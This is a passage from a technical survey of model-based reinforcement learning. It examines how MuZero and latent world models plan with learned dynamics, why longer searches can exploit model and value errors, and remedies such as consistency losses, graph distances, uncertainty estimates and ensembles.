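Hamrick and colleagues then gave trained agents up to 625 simulations per move on every task except Go. Most agents had trained with 50, but the Sokoban agents had trained with 25 and the Minipacman agents with 10. Acrobot and Sokoban improved slightly, Minipacman got worse, and the other tasks showed no clear trend. Across tasks, the median score with 625 simulations was 4.7 points below the score with the usual number.

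With 25 or more simulations, replacing the learned model with the real simulator gave a median gain of only about 2 points over the usual agent. In Ms. Pac-Man, however, the score more than doubled with 625 simulations. The simulator contains information that the agent's frames don't show, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible, so no learned model could be expected to match that gain.

Planning also helped agents little in unfamiliar mazes. Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. Searching with the learned model gave very slight gains up to 125 simulations, after which scores fell sharply. Searching with the real simulator helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but scores levelled off far below those of agents trained on the new kind of maze.

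These agents were weaker than those in the original MuZero paper. The complete MuZero scored about 45,000 in Ms. Pac-Man after 150,000 training steps, compared with 243,000 after a million steps in the original paper. The value of search in the test may be different for agents trained that long.

*Motus2* (2026) also found, in a much smaller robot experiment, that a model helped more in training than at run time. Using the model to improve the policy raised average success on two tasks from 65% to 72.5%, while using it to choose among candidate actions raised success from 65% to 67.5%. Each version had 40 trials, so the second gain is one extra success.

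### MuZero's own experiments

Schrittwieser and colleagues had earlier tested how far MuZero benefits from longer searches. In Go, they gave trained copies of MuZero and AlphaZero up to 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as the searches used in training. MuZero kept pace with AlphaZero across this range, even though AlphaZero searched with the exact rules. This is good evidence that the learned model of Go stays useful in much larger searches, but the two programs also had different policy and value networks, so the comparison doesn't test the model alone.

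MuZero's average score across the 57 Atari games rose only until about 100 simulations per move, then stayed level or fell slightly. It already played well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy network. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that longer searches stop helping because the model is less accurate in Atari than in Go. Simulator tests by Hamrick and colleagues support this only in part, since longer searches with a perfect model helped in Ms. Pac-Man but not in Hero. Another explanation is that the policy network has already learned most of what a search could find.

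In Ms. Pac-Man, Schrittwieser and colleagues also varied the amount of search during training. An agent with only six simulations per move, too few to try every action once, still learned an effective policy. Agents with more simulations learned faster and reached much higher scores.

The last experiment in the MuZero paper removed search. The network size and amount of training stayed the same, but the network was trained by Q-learning, a model-free method that learns the value of each action from the reward and the best value at the next step. On Ms. Pac-Man, this agent matched R2D2, another model-free agent, but learned more slowly than MuZero and ended with a much lower score. Network size alone therefore doesn't explain MuZero's result. The experiment can't separate the effect of search from that of MuZero's other training losses, because the Q-learning agent had neither.

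### How accurate the model is for other policies

A planner has to evaluate actions that the data-collecting policy wouldn't take, and the bound by Grimm and colleagues doesn't cover those actions. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured the size of this problem using 30 agents trained on Cart Pole, 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a small spacecraft, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout.

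For a sequence of h actions from a given state, they compared the real and predicted rewards:

error = | Σₖ γᵏ rₜ₊ₖ − Σₖ γᵏ r̂ₜ₊ₖ |,  k = 0, …, h − 1

In the corridor model with the false reward, moving left twice from A has a predicted return of 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and a real return of 0, so the error is 1.8. Moving right twice has an error of 0. To evaluate a policy, He and colleagues averaged the real and predicted returns over the action sequences the policy would produce, then took the difference.

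The first test used the easiest case, the agent's own policy, which had collected the training data. The error was close to zero for one or two steps but grew steadily with the horizon, even though the longest horizon tested was the same as in training (ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, five in Breakout). The trained models were therefore not value equivalent even for this policy.

Next, He and colleagues listed every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two environments, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. The model's error increased as the sequences became less likely, in all three environments and at every stage of training they examined. This pattern seemed to become stronger as training went on. They suggest that the agent's choices become more predictable, which would leave less data about the alternatives.

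Many unlikely sequences are bad, and errors about them need not hurt planning as long as the model doesn't overrate them. For the third test, He and colleagues therefore took the model from one point in training and measured how well it evaluated the same agent's policy from another point. Each model was most accurate for the policy from the same point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about later, better policies. If a model doesn't assign a high value to a better policy, searching longer won't find that policy. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because different policies earn similar rewards over only five steps.

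### Removing the prior

In the corridor, a strong policy prior kept the search away from the false reward for a long time. He and colleagues tested whether priors protect trained agents in the same way. They ran the tree search with either the learned model or the true one, and with either the policy prior or a uniform prior. To keep the value network from hiding the model's faults, they evaluated each new node by playing random actions from it in the model. These rollouts lasted up to 16 steps in Cart Pole, 128 in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout.

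With a uniform prior, search in the learned model worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though far less well than search in the true model. In Lunar Lander and Breakout it failed completely, while search in the true model did not. With the policy prior and enough simulations, search in the learned model beat the policy network in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but by much less than the same search in the true model. In Breakout, more simulations improved play, but search in the learned model never beat the policy network.

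The setup makes the learned model look worse than it would in normal use. Random play mostly produces action sequences that the agent would rarely choose, which is where the model is least accurate. The rollouts are also much longer than the five or ten steps used in training. When the same agents searched as usual with the value network, they did substantially better than their policy networks in all three environments, including Breakout. The test shows that the model can't replace the environment on its own, and that the value network accounts for part of what MuZero gains by planning.

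To check directly whether the prior avoids errors, He and colleagues also recorded the paths that the search followed early in training in Cart Pole. The predicted returns were more accurate with the policy prior than with the uniform one, and the search stayed closer to the actions that the agent normally takes. The prior therefore directs the search to promising actions, which would help even with a perfect model, and also keeps the search where the model has data.

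Errors in the value function cause similar problems. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's search with breadth-first search, which ignores the prior, tries every action at one depth before going deeper, and picks the action with the highest value found. Performance collapsed on their tasks, even when the search used the real simulator. In Sokoban, which has five actions, five simulations are enough to try each action once, but choosing the one with the highest value was still much worse than following the policy network. Since the simulator's dynamics were exact, the faulty values must have come from the value network, which had been trained on few examples of what follows an unlikely move.

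### Why more search can make plans worse

A planner picks the plan with the highest predicted value. That value may be high because the plan is good or because the model overestimates it, and the planner cannot distinguish the two cases. The more plans it evaluates, the more likely it is to find one whose value the model greatly overestimates.

Suppose a planner has found a familiar plan worth 1, and the model predicts its value exactly. The planner then considers some unfamiliar plans. Each is worth 0, but the model's predictions of their values have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The errors are unbiased, and the model overrates these plans no more often than it underrates them.

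| Unfamiliar plans considered | Chance of choosing one of them | Average predicted value of the choice | Average real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 1.08 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 82% | 1.59 | 0.18 |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 2.51 | Nearly 0 |

The predicted value keeps rising while the real value falls. Searching more would help if some of the unfamiliar plans were better than the familiar one and the prediction errors were smaller than the real differences between plans.

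In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) observed the same divergence in released models. They ran the CEM planner on DINO-WM, in a task where an agent has to pass through a door in a wall, and carried out the current plan in the simulator after every iteration. The success rate peaked at 56% after 11 iterations, then fell to 39% after the usual 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking. CEM found a working plan at some iteration for 122 of the 148 problems, but by iteration 30 it had replaced 64 of these plans with ones that failed.

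The effect is common but not universal. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, the figure was at most 8%, and for DINO-WM it was zero on two tasks. They ran each plan from start to finish without new observations. An agent that replans as it goes can correct some of these failures.

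Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will succeed but it fails, by analogy with images that researchers optimise to fool a classifier. The model's own predictions don't reveal such plans. On the door task, the predicted distance to the goal was no better than guessing at separating failing plans from working ones, and nearly every failing plan ended in a predicted state that looked like a real one. Many of these plans used actions larger than any in the training data, but limiting actions to the normal range only reduced the share of lost problems from 52% to 37%. On the Cube task with LeWM, where just 3% of actions were out of range, the limit did not change that share, because the planner combined ordinary actions into sequences whose outcomes the model predicted wrongly.

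Planners that follow gradients have the same weakness. *CriticJEPA* (2026) describes a planner that adjusts its actions over up to 90 gradient steps, tested on 720 situations from a maze task. The extra steps mostly improved the plan's score under the model, not the result of carrying it out. Comparing a few fixed plans is less demanding, because the model only has to rank them correctly. A gradient planner is also affected by how the model's error changes with the actions, and even a small error can change sharply.

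Value functions can make search harmful even when the dynamics function is good. In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) compared TD-MPC2 with MR.Q, which learns a dynamics function only to shape its hidden state and never plans with it. Their dynamics functions were about equally accurate over three steps. Adding the same planner to both agents improved TD-MPC2 on nearly all the control tasks and made MR.Q consistently worse. Chang and colleagues attribute MR.Q's decline to overestimated values. The value function is trained on the assumption that the policy network will choose the next action, but the planner chooses different actions, including some that the value function has had little chance to learn about and overestimates.

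MuZero's tree search is less prone to this problem than CEM because its prior discourages unfamiliar actions and the search averages the values it finds instead of keeping only the highest. A later section explains how this averaging cancels errors and why very large searches can still make play worse.

### Is the model mainly a richer network?

Because the model supports so little improvement by planning, He and colleagues speculate that MuZero may succeed mainly because the model gives it a more powerful network for representing policies and values. On this view, unrolling the dynamics function during training teaches the encoder useful features, and the search matters less than it appears to.

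MR.Q shows that an agent can benefit from a model in this way. It performs as well as the best agents of its kind, although it uses its dynamics function only to learn features. The conjecture would also explain why MuZero's policy network plays most Atari games nearly as well without search as with it.

In Sokoban, an agent that used search only to collect data scored 0, while one that also used it to compute training targets scored 88.1. Both had the same networks and the same five-step training. The only difference was that the first agent's targets came from a one-step lookahead and the second's from a full search, so using the model to look further ahead must have mattered. The same change raised the score in Go from 34.5 to 55.5 but slightly lowered it in Hero and Minipacman.

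The gains from search after training are also hard to explain if the model only shapes features. In Go, MuZero still matched AlphaZero when both had a hundred times the usual search time. Even in He and colleagues' tests, planning in the learned model beat the policy network in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander without help from the value network.

So the conjecture may explain some of MuZero's success in Breakout and similar games, but it explains Go and Sokoban poorly. He and colleagues did not test board games or puzzles, where looking ahead matters most. They also caution that their results don't carry over directly to agents with extra losses, such as EfficientZero's consistency loss, which might make the model more accurate for unfamiliar policies.

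### When a perfect model isn't enough

Planning can also fail when the model makes no errors at all. Chang and colleagues give an example in which one of A actions moves the agent along a chain towards a reward, and any other action ends its chances for good. If the planner samples m sequences of n actions at random, the probability that at least one of them stays on the chain is

1 − (1 − 1/Aⁿ)ᵐ

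With 10 actions and 1,000 randomly sampled sequences, the chance that at least one sequence stays on the chain is 63% for three steps and about one in ten million for ten steps. Even a perfect value function doesn't help if the planner uses it only to evaluate the ends of sampled sequences, because almost every sequence has left the chain by then. An agent that followed the same value function one step at a time would never leave the chain.

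*Search or Scoring?* (2026) tests whether a failure comes from the search or the model by comparing the model's scores for the planner's chosen actions and for an expert's actions that are known to reach the goal. If the expert's actions score better, the planner failed to find them. If the planner's failed actions score better, a larger search won't help. Both kinds of failure occurred, depending on the model and the task. While the model's errors were small, the planner mostly failed because it never sampled the right actions. Once the errors grew, the planner selected the actions that the model overrated most.

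Search failures can be common. In *IMWM* (2026), replacing a learned dynamics function with the real environment barely improved a CEM planner, and made it worse on one task. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) kept the models fixed and changed how CEM samples its actions. This raised the success rate in all nine combinations of model and benchmark with the same amount of computation. The planner therefore caused some failures that earlier papers would have attributed to the models.

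A planner also needs a good way to score a plan that stops before the goal. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) tested this in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, using simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a drawer. They trained dynamics functions on top of five frozen image and video encoders. At each test point, the model predicted the hidden states that would follow from an expert's next five steps and from 100 random alternatives. It scored each sequence by how close any of its predicted states came to a target from later in the expert's recording.

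A target counted as within range if, on average, no more than 10% of the random sequences scored better than the expert's. The range was five to ten steps, depending on the encoder, while the expert took between 16 and 53 steps to complete the tasks. A dynamics function with 81 times as many parameters predicted better but had the same range. For the best encoder, training on longer unrolled sequences extended the range from five steps to ten, but lengthening the sequences further did not help.

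Planning failed on distant targets mainly because of how plans were scored, not because of errors in the learned model. When Alrasheed and colleagues planned with the real simulator on 16 tasks, still looking only five steps ahead, success fell from 92% with targets five steps away to 41% with targets twenty steps away. Planning with the learned model succeeded in 76% of trials at five steps and 40% at twenty, so perfect prediction gave almost no advantage at the longer distance. The score rewards getting closer to the target at every step. A robot may first have to move its gripper away from the target position to grasp an object, and a five-step plan that does so scores worse than one that heads straight for the target.

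Planning all the way to the target largely removed this problem in the ranking test. With twenty-step rollouts and targets twenty steps away, the expert's actions ranked above every random alternative on the four tasks tested. The effect on control was smaller. The robot had only a picture of the finished task and replanned after every step. Extending its rollouts from five steps to thirty raised success from 30% to 47% with the same total computation, and to 52% with six times as much. Giving the five-step planner intermediate targets from an expert's recording raised success to 76%, but such recordings are rarely available.

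Better predictions became useful once the rollout was long enough. On eight of the tasks with targets twenty steps away, five-step planning succeeded in 3.8% of trials with the real simulator and 16.9% with the learned model. With twenty-step rollouts and the same amount of computation, planning succeeded in 46.3% of trials with the simulator and 29.4% with the learned model. The two planners measured distance differently, one between physical positions and the other between hidden states, so these differences don't come from prediction accuracy alone.

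Alrasheed and colleagues didn't test MuZero or TD-MPC2, and their result may not apply to those systems in the same form. Both add a learned value at the end of each plan, which can reward moving the gripper into position while the goal is still far away. This lets them plan over short horizons but also makes them depend on a value function that may overrate unfamiliar states.

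## Reducing model errors and limiting their harm

A planner can fail because the hidden state drifts as the model unrolls it, because it ranks plans in the wrong order even when the model predicts their outcomes well, or because it relies on predictions about situations outside the training data. These faults need different remedies. Some make the model more accurate, while others change how the planner uses an inaccurate model.

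### Hidden states that drift

MuZero's loss lets an unrolled hidden state move away from the one the encoder would compute. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, linked the two in EfficientZero by adding a consistency loss:

L_c = − Σₖ₌₁⁵ cos( Q(P(ẑₖ)), sg(P(h(oₜ₊ₖ))) )

Here ẑₖ is the hidden state after k unrolled steps, h is the encoder, and P and Q are small extra networks that planning doesn't use. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. As in TD-MPC2, the stop-gradient makes training move the prediction towards the encoding of the real observation. The target contains hundreds of numbers at every step.

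Before EfficientZero, *Learning Powerful Policies by Using Consistent Dynamics Model* (2019) penalised gaps between a model's rollouts and real observations, and de Vries and colleagues tried similar penalties on two simple tasks with mixed results. EfficientZero's version of this penalty, called a consistency loss, had a much larger effect on 26 Atari games with two hours of play each. Removing it cut the median human-normalised score from 109.0% to 34.0% and the mean from 194.3% to 88.1%.

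Ye and colleagues also froze the trained networks and trained a decoder to reconstruct frames from their hidden states. When the networks had been trained with the consistency loss, the decoder produced recognisable frames up to five steps ahead. Without that loss, it could reconstruct only the current frame. The unrolled hidden states had clearly drifted, although they may still have held the information in a form this decoder couldn't decode.

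Two other changes in EfficientZero matter less. The first deals with rewards whose timing is hard to predict. In Pong, a player who stands still will miss the ball, but it is hard to tell at which step the opponent will score. The search uses only the sum of the rewards along the unrolled path, so EfficientZero predicts that sum. Without this change, the median score fell to 55.2%. The second corrects value targets from old games by counting fewer of the old rewards and running a new search from an earlier position. Without it, the median fell to 83.6%.

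In *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov (2026) built ObjectZero on the code of EfficientZero V2, by Wang and colleagues. ObjectZero splits an image into objects and predicts a vector for each one. Its consistency loss is a plain squared error. On two simulated robot tasks, it did about as well as EfficientZero V2, so the split into objects brought no clear gain.

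A consistency loss makes the dynamics function agree with the encoder, but it can't ensure that the encoder keeps important information, such as the velocities missing from LeWM's one-frame version. Other losses address related faults. The reconstruction loss that Hamrick and colleagues added to MuZero trains the hidden state to predict more, and Voelcker and colleagues' variance correction keeps a stochastic model from predicting too little variance.

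### Accurate predictions, wrong choices

A planner only compares plans, so prediction errors do no harm if the best plan still ranks first. Suppose three plans end at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from the goal. If a model predicts 11, 12 and 13, every prediction is off by 10, but the planner still correctly picks the first plan. A model that predicts 2.1, 2 and 3 is much more accurate, but it causes the planner to pick the second.

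Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, measure the harmful part of the error. If cₖ is the true cost of plan k and ĉₖ the predicted cost, their decision-relevant residual is

DRR = min over a > 0 and b of maxₖ | a ĉₖ + b − cₖ |

The DRR is the error that remains after the best possible rescaling and shift. The chosen plan's cost exceeds the best plan's by at most 2 × DRR. The DRR is 0 for the first model above and 0.55 for the second, and planning with the second model gives a plan whose cost is 1 higher than the best plan's.

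Lu and colleagues further trained released LeWM and DINO-WM models in 18 combinations of model, task and training method, and prediction error fell in all of them. It fell by 23% both for DINO-WM on Push-T and for LeWM on Cube. However, training closed 57% of the gap between choosing with the model's predictions and choosing with the true outcomes on Push-T, but only 8% on Cube, which is within the noise. Across the 18 combinations, the improvement in choices correlated more strongly with the fall in the residual (rank correlation 0.82) than with the fall in squared error (0.61).

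The residual shows that a model ranks plans badly, but not why. Four other papers from 2026 offer explanations, all based mainly on LeWM.

**Weak traces of actions.** In *ATM*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that a planner can't choose well between actions if their effects look alike in the hidden state. They train two probes to recover the action from successive hidden states, one using the encoded next state and the other the predicted one, and test each probe on both kinds. Testing a probe on the kind it wasn't trained on matters because a dynamics function receives the action as input and can copy it into its prediction. If the corridor model added 0.01 to its output for left and 0.02 for right, a probe trained on predictions could recover the action perfectly from them but would fail on encoded states, which lack these offsets.

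On Cube, models whose real transitions revealed the action more clearly planned better, with a rank correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.50 for prediction loss. Adding a training loss for recovering the action from real transitions raised success from 74% to 84%, while applying the loss to predicted transitions raised it only to 78%. The explanation fits Two-Room less well, because the same loss on real transitions raised success from 87% to 92% while the probe's error barely changed, and the version for predicted transitions raised success to 94%.

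**Distances that rank plans wrongly.** Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, ask whether a plan that ends closer to the goal in hidden-state space also ends closer in the environment. Let c be the real final distance and ĉ the distance between hidden states. If the encoder stretches distances by a factor between μ and L, and the prediction error is at most ε, then

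μ c − ε ≤ ĉ ≤ L c + ε

This guarantees the right order for two plans only if μ c₂ > L c₁ + 2ε. With μ = 1, L = 2 and ε = 0.1, a plan that ends at distance 1 is certain to rank above another only if the other ends at a distance greater than 2.2, and the final distances of good plans are usually closer together than that.

Measurements on Push-T show the same problem. The rank correlation between the two distances was 0.40 for LeWM's random initial plans, 0.23 halfway through the CEM search and 0.04 among the final 30 plans. The proposed remedy, DA-LeWM, adds one loss for recovering the action from successive hidden states and another for predicting a demonstrator's next action from the current hidden state and the goal. It raised the initial correlation to 0.54 but left the final one near zero. After one pass through the training data, DA-LeWM had a success rate of 92.7%, against 49.3% for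 LeWM. After ten passes, the rates were 98.7% and 96%, so faster learning accounts for much of the benefit. Each version had only one training run.

**Goals that are near but out of reach.** *Predictive but Not Plannable* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) points to two mismatches in LeWM. The model learns to predict one step ahead but is used to plan over many, and its distance to a goal doesn't reflect how many steps the goal takes to reach. The paper's method, RC-aux, trains the model on predictions unrolled over several steps. It also trains a network R(z, z′, h) to estimate whether the agent can reach z′ from z within h steps. If a recording shows z′ five steps after z, the label is "no" for h = 3 and "yes" for h = 8. The planner can then favor plans that pass through states from which the goal seems reachable in time.

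The largest gain was on Wall, where the agent has to pass through a door. Success rose to 83.6%, from 52.8% for a LeWM model with extra training. Multi-step prediction alone gave 69.6%. The reachability labels come from recorded routes, which may be longer than necessary. In the corridor, a recording of left, right, right would label G as out of reach from A within two steps, although two moves right are enough.

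Zu and colleagues retrained RC-aux under their own protocol and found small gains over LeWM of 0.7 points on Two-Room and 3.8 on Cube, with slight losses on Push-T and Reacher. They didn't test it on Wall, and they used LeWM's standard planner settings, which may have left out the reachability score.

*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) suggests that LeWM's hidden states lie on a curved surface. A straight line between two states can leave that surface, so its length can understate how far apart they are along it. In one Two-Room example, straight-line distance was good at ranking positions within 12 pixels of the goal (a correlation of 0.91) but not positions across the whole map (−0.17). Some regions far from the goal looked close by this measure, and the agent got stuck there.

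They leave the trained model alone and replace the distance. They encode a sample of training observations and link each one to its nearest neighbours, provided that the closeness is mutual. The cost of a plan that ends at q, with the goal at g, is then the shortest route through this graph:

C(q, g) = minᵢⱼ [ ‖q − vᵢ‖ + Dᵢⱼ + ‖vⱼ − g‖ ]

Here vᵢ and vⱼ are graph points near q and g, and Dᵢⱼ is the length of the shortest path between them. If q and g are close neighbours, the cost is the straight-line distance. For the most distant goals, success rose from 27% to 95% on Two-Room, 81% to 100% on Reacher, 35% to 51% on Cube and 13% to 28% on Push-T. Each CEM search took at most 7% longer. Giving the original planner four times as many candidates raised success by at most 3.2 percentage points.

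### Where the diagnoses agree

All four papers find that low prediction error doesn't ensure good planning. Two of them show that the hidden state holds the information needed for planning. Probes work about equally well on LeWM and DA-LeWM, and You et al. recovered a map of the two rooms from LeWM's hidden states.

Researchers disagree about what needs repair. The best evidence comes from tests by You and colleagues, which replaced the learned dynamics function with the real simulator. On Two-Room with the most distant goals, exact predictions didn't improve planning with the straight-line distance, which succeeded in 19% of trials, while planning with the graph distance succeeded in all of them. The main problem there was therefore the straight-line distance. On Cube, exact predictions raised the success rate with the graph distance from 50% to 74%, so prediction errors also caused failures.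 The remaining failures may involve contact, since a gripper holding a cube and one just beside it can have similar hidden states, even though only the first can lift the cube.

Chen and colleagues and Wang and colleagues use nearly the same action-recovery loss but explain its success differently, so the gains from action recovery can't show which explanation is right. Wang and colleagues' explanation is also incomplete. On Push-T, action recovery alone and full DA-LeWM had almost the same correlation on random plans (0.42 and 0.41), but action recovery alone had a success rate of 64.0%, compared with 92.7% for full DA-LeWM.

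None of the four papers compares all the remedies on the same models. In Zu and colleagues' partial comparison on Cube, a method with an action-recovery loss reached 81.9%, against 70.3% for RC-aux and 66.5% for LeWM. But one of its three training runs on Two-Room collapsed. The results suggest that the main fault depends on the task, and that distance matters most for navigation while the effects of actions matter more for handling objects.

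### Regions without data

Changing the training loss cannot make up for data the agent never collected, but the agent can estimate where its predictions have too little data behind them. The resulting uncertainty is called epistemic, and more data would reduce it, unlike the randomness of the corridor's lamp.

Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*, pass this uncertainty back through the search tree together with the values. They estimate the variance of each predicted reward from how often the agent has visited similar states, or from a network that measures novelty. Another network estimates the variance of the value at the end of the path. If the errors are independent, a path of m actions has the variance

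Var(G) = Var(r̂₁) + γ² Var(r̂₂) + … + γ²ᵐ⁻² Var(r̂ₘ) + γ²ᵐ Var(v̂)

The search averages the square roots of these variances over all visits to an action to get σ. It then selects actions using Q + βσ in place of Q.

The sign of β determines whether the agent avoids or seeks uncertainty. In the corridor example, suppose the model's false, untested prediction of a reward of 2 for moving left twice has a standard deviation of 2, and all its other predictions have 0. The path to that reward then has a predicted value of 2.53 and a σ of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. With β = −1, the path scores 0.73, below the 0.9 for going right, so a cautious agent goes right. Like a strong policy prior, this avoids the error but doesn't correct it. With β = 1, the path scores 4.33, so an exploring agent goes left twice and finds no reward. Training on that experience then removes the error.

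Oren and colleagues tested only exploration. In Deep Sea, a grid where the agent moves down one row at a time, the only large reward is in the far corner. With 40 rows, random play finds it about once in a trillion attempts. Ordinary AlphaZero solved only the smallest grid, in a single run. MuZero with uncertainty estimates in its search solved large grids with far fewer interactions than a version that estimated uncertainty without searching. The version without search solved the 40-row grid in two of five runs and never solved the 50-row grid.

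In another test, AlphaZero had to write programs in a language with a single instruction. The shortest known solution to one task is among about 16 million possibilities. Using uncertainty again greatly reduced the number of attempts. It helped most when the agent counted how often it had seen a program's results rather than how often it had seen the complete state.

The usual policy prior works against exploration, so Oren and colleagues trained a separate prior for exploring. Learned dynamics are harder to handle than learned rewards, because an error in one hidden state makes every later state less certain. The MuZero version succeeded in Deep Sea without accounting for this growing uncertainty, but that may not work in less orderly environments.

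### Combining several models

Another way to detect unreliable predictions is to train several models and see where they disagree. Lu and colleagues use three copies trained with different random seeds. They put each model's costs on a common scale, then choose the plan with the lowest

average cost + β × (standard deviation across models)

Averaging helps because when one model overestimates a plan's value by chance, the others may not. In the earlier example of ten worthless plans whose predicted values have random errors, averaging three models with independent errors would cut the chance of choosing a worthless plan from 82% to 35%. With 100 such plans, the chance would be 99% even with averaging.

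Real models' errors are far from independent. By Lu and colleagues' measure, between 0% and 28% of a model's error was not shared with copies that differed only in their random seed. Combining the copies raised LeWM's success on Push-T from 89.6% to 92.0%, while a single model with three times as many candidate plans reached 89.3%. The average gain over nine comparisons was only 0.5 percentage points, and planning took about three times as long.

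Penalizing disagreement was less useful than averaging. On fixed sets of plans, averaging alone beat a single model in 16 of 18 cases, and adding the penalty reduced this to 12. The penalty helped slightly when the agent could replan on Push-T.

### Short horizons and frequent replanning

Replanning limits how far errors can build up. If a model's predictions of a robot arm's movement are off by 1 millimetre per step, always in the same direction, the predicted position is off by 25 millimetres after 25 steps without a new observation. If the robot observes the arm and replans every five steps, each new plan starts from the true position and the error never exceeds 5 millimetres.

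This may be why a model that scores better at choosing plans sometimes succeeds no more often. For DINO-WM on Push-T, Lu and colleagues' training closed more than half of the gap in choosing plans, but success with replanning went from 91% to 90%. Replanning may already have corrected most of the poor choices, although a 91% success rate also left little room for improvement.

Replanning doesn't help against an error that recurs in every plan. In the corridor, an agent whose model predicts the false reward moves left and stays in A. If its encoder uses only the current observation, the agent gets the same hidden state, makes the same plan and moves left again, forever. LeWM's agents in Two-Room got stuck in much the same way despite replanning.

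A shorter horizon can keep the planner from reaching such an error. A planner that looks one step ahead in the corridor does not reach the false reward, and compares 0.9 for right with 0.81 for left. But it then relies on the value function, which may also be wrong, for everything after that step.

### Matching remedies to symptoms

In the table, "model" marks a remedy that can make the model more faithful, and "planner" marks one that only makes an unfaithful model safer to use. Action recovery is a partial case because it helps the hidden state keep the effects of actions but doesn't ensure the dynamics function predicts them correctly.

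| Symptom | Likely fault | Remedy | Cost | What improves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrolled hidden states move away from encoded ones | The loss doesn't compare them | Consistency loss over several steps | More computation in training; may favour dropping what is hard to predict | Model |
| One-step predictions are good but long ones are poor | Training covers only one step | Multi-step prediction | Longer unrolling in training | Model |
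| A probe can't recover actions from real transitions | The encoder loses their effects | Action-recovery loss | A small network in training; some runs may collapse | Model, in part |
| The agent gets stuck far from the goal, even with exact predictions | The distance is misleading | Graph distance or reachability score | A stored graph, or retraining with imperfect labels | Planner; RC-aux also changes the model |
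| Plans through unfamiliar situations disappoint | Missing data | Explore uncertain regions, then retrain | More interaction, some of it risky | Model |
| The same, but exploring is unsafe or impossible | Missing data | Subtract uncertainty from the value | Missed opportunities; untested in Oren and colleagues' search | Planner |
| Copies of the model prefer different plans | Errors specific to each training run | Average several models | Three times the training and planning for three models | Planner |
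| Plans start well and then go off course | Small errors build up | Replan more often | More planning per action | Planner |
| Only the later part of each plan is unreliable | The horizon is too long for the model | Shorten the horizon | Greater dependence on the value function | Planner |

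## Reading the hidden state

A programmer can print every action MuZero's search tried, the value returned and the number of visits to each node. But each node is a hidden state, so the printout doesn't show which situation it represents. Researchers read hidden states by converting them back into pictures or known quantities. To test whether the agent uses this information, they edit the hidden state and check whether the agent's predictions or behaviour change to match.

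### Decoding MuZero

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained small versions of MuZero with a decoder on five games: 9 × 9 Go, Gomoku, Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Pong. In Gomoku, two players take turns placing stones on a 15 × 15 board, and the first to get five in a row wins. The loss was

L = L_MuZero + λ_d L_d + λ_c L_c

Here L_MuZero is the usual loss, L_d is the error of the decoded observations over the six hidden states in a training example, and L_c is a consistency loss like EfficientZero's. In the board games, λ_d was 1 and λ_c was 0. For Atari, whose images are harder to learn, the researchers set λ_d to 25 and λ_c to 1.

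The first experiment decoded hidden states that the encoder had computed from real observations. The decoded boards were accurate for positions from late in training. The Atari frames mostly had the right outlines, but the ball was missing in Breakout and the ghosts were blurry in Ms. Pac-Man. In every game, the results were worse for positions from the start of training, which the finished agent would rarely reach. Blurry stones appeared in the wrong places on the boards, and the bricks in Breakout, the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man and the ball in Pong faded or vanished.

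The hidden state may still contain the ball when the picture does not, as with DreamerV3 in Pong. The Breakout agent chooses its moves from the hidden state alone, and it averaged 359 points, compared with about 30 for the human tester used for MuZero's Atari scores. It could hardly have scored so well without some information about the ball.

Guei and colleagues then unrolled the dynamics function for up to 20 steps and decoded the results into images. In the board games, the images stayed clear for the first few steps but were blurry by step 20. The Atari images became inaccurate sooner, especially in the score display and small moving objects. When the model unrolled whole games from the first observation, the decoded boards followed the real game's path in a PCA plot. The Atari frames followed it only over five unrolled steps, the number used in training.

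Across 500 games from early in training and 500 from late in training, errors generally grew as the model unrolled further. He and colleagues had found the same for rewards. In Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, however, the errors levelled off after about 100 steps. In Pong, the value and reward errors jumped at regular intervals because the model predicted points at slightly the wrong moment, the same timing problem that EfficientZero addresses by predicting sums of rewards. In Go and Gomoku, the model predicted the first player's moves better than the second player's, but the paper gives no reason.

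### Values past the end of the game

The researchers also decoded every node in part of a Gomoku search tree. Nodes for legal positions gave clear boards, but several nodes represented impossible positions. In one, the search had placed a stone on an occupied point. In another, the search had continued after Black won, and White had also completed a row of five. MuZero's search can make such moves because it receives the list of legal moves only at the root.

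The boards decoded from impossible nodes were blurry, which suggests that these nodes were unlike the states the model was trained on. But the values after Black's win continued to favour Black, even when White later made a row of five, and they favoured Black more strongly at nodes further past the end of the game.

Nodes past the end of the game become more common in the last few moves and in larger searches, because the search runs out of legal moves to try. To check the predicted values at such nodes more widely, Guei and colleagues unrolled the model through 500 whole games and then for another 100 steps. The values stayed close to the game's result for about ten steps past the end, twice as many as the model unrolls in a training example.

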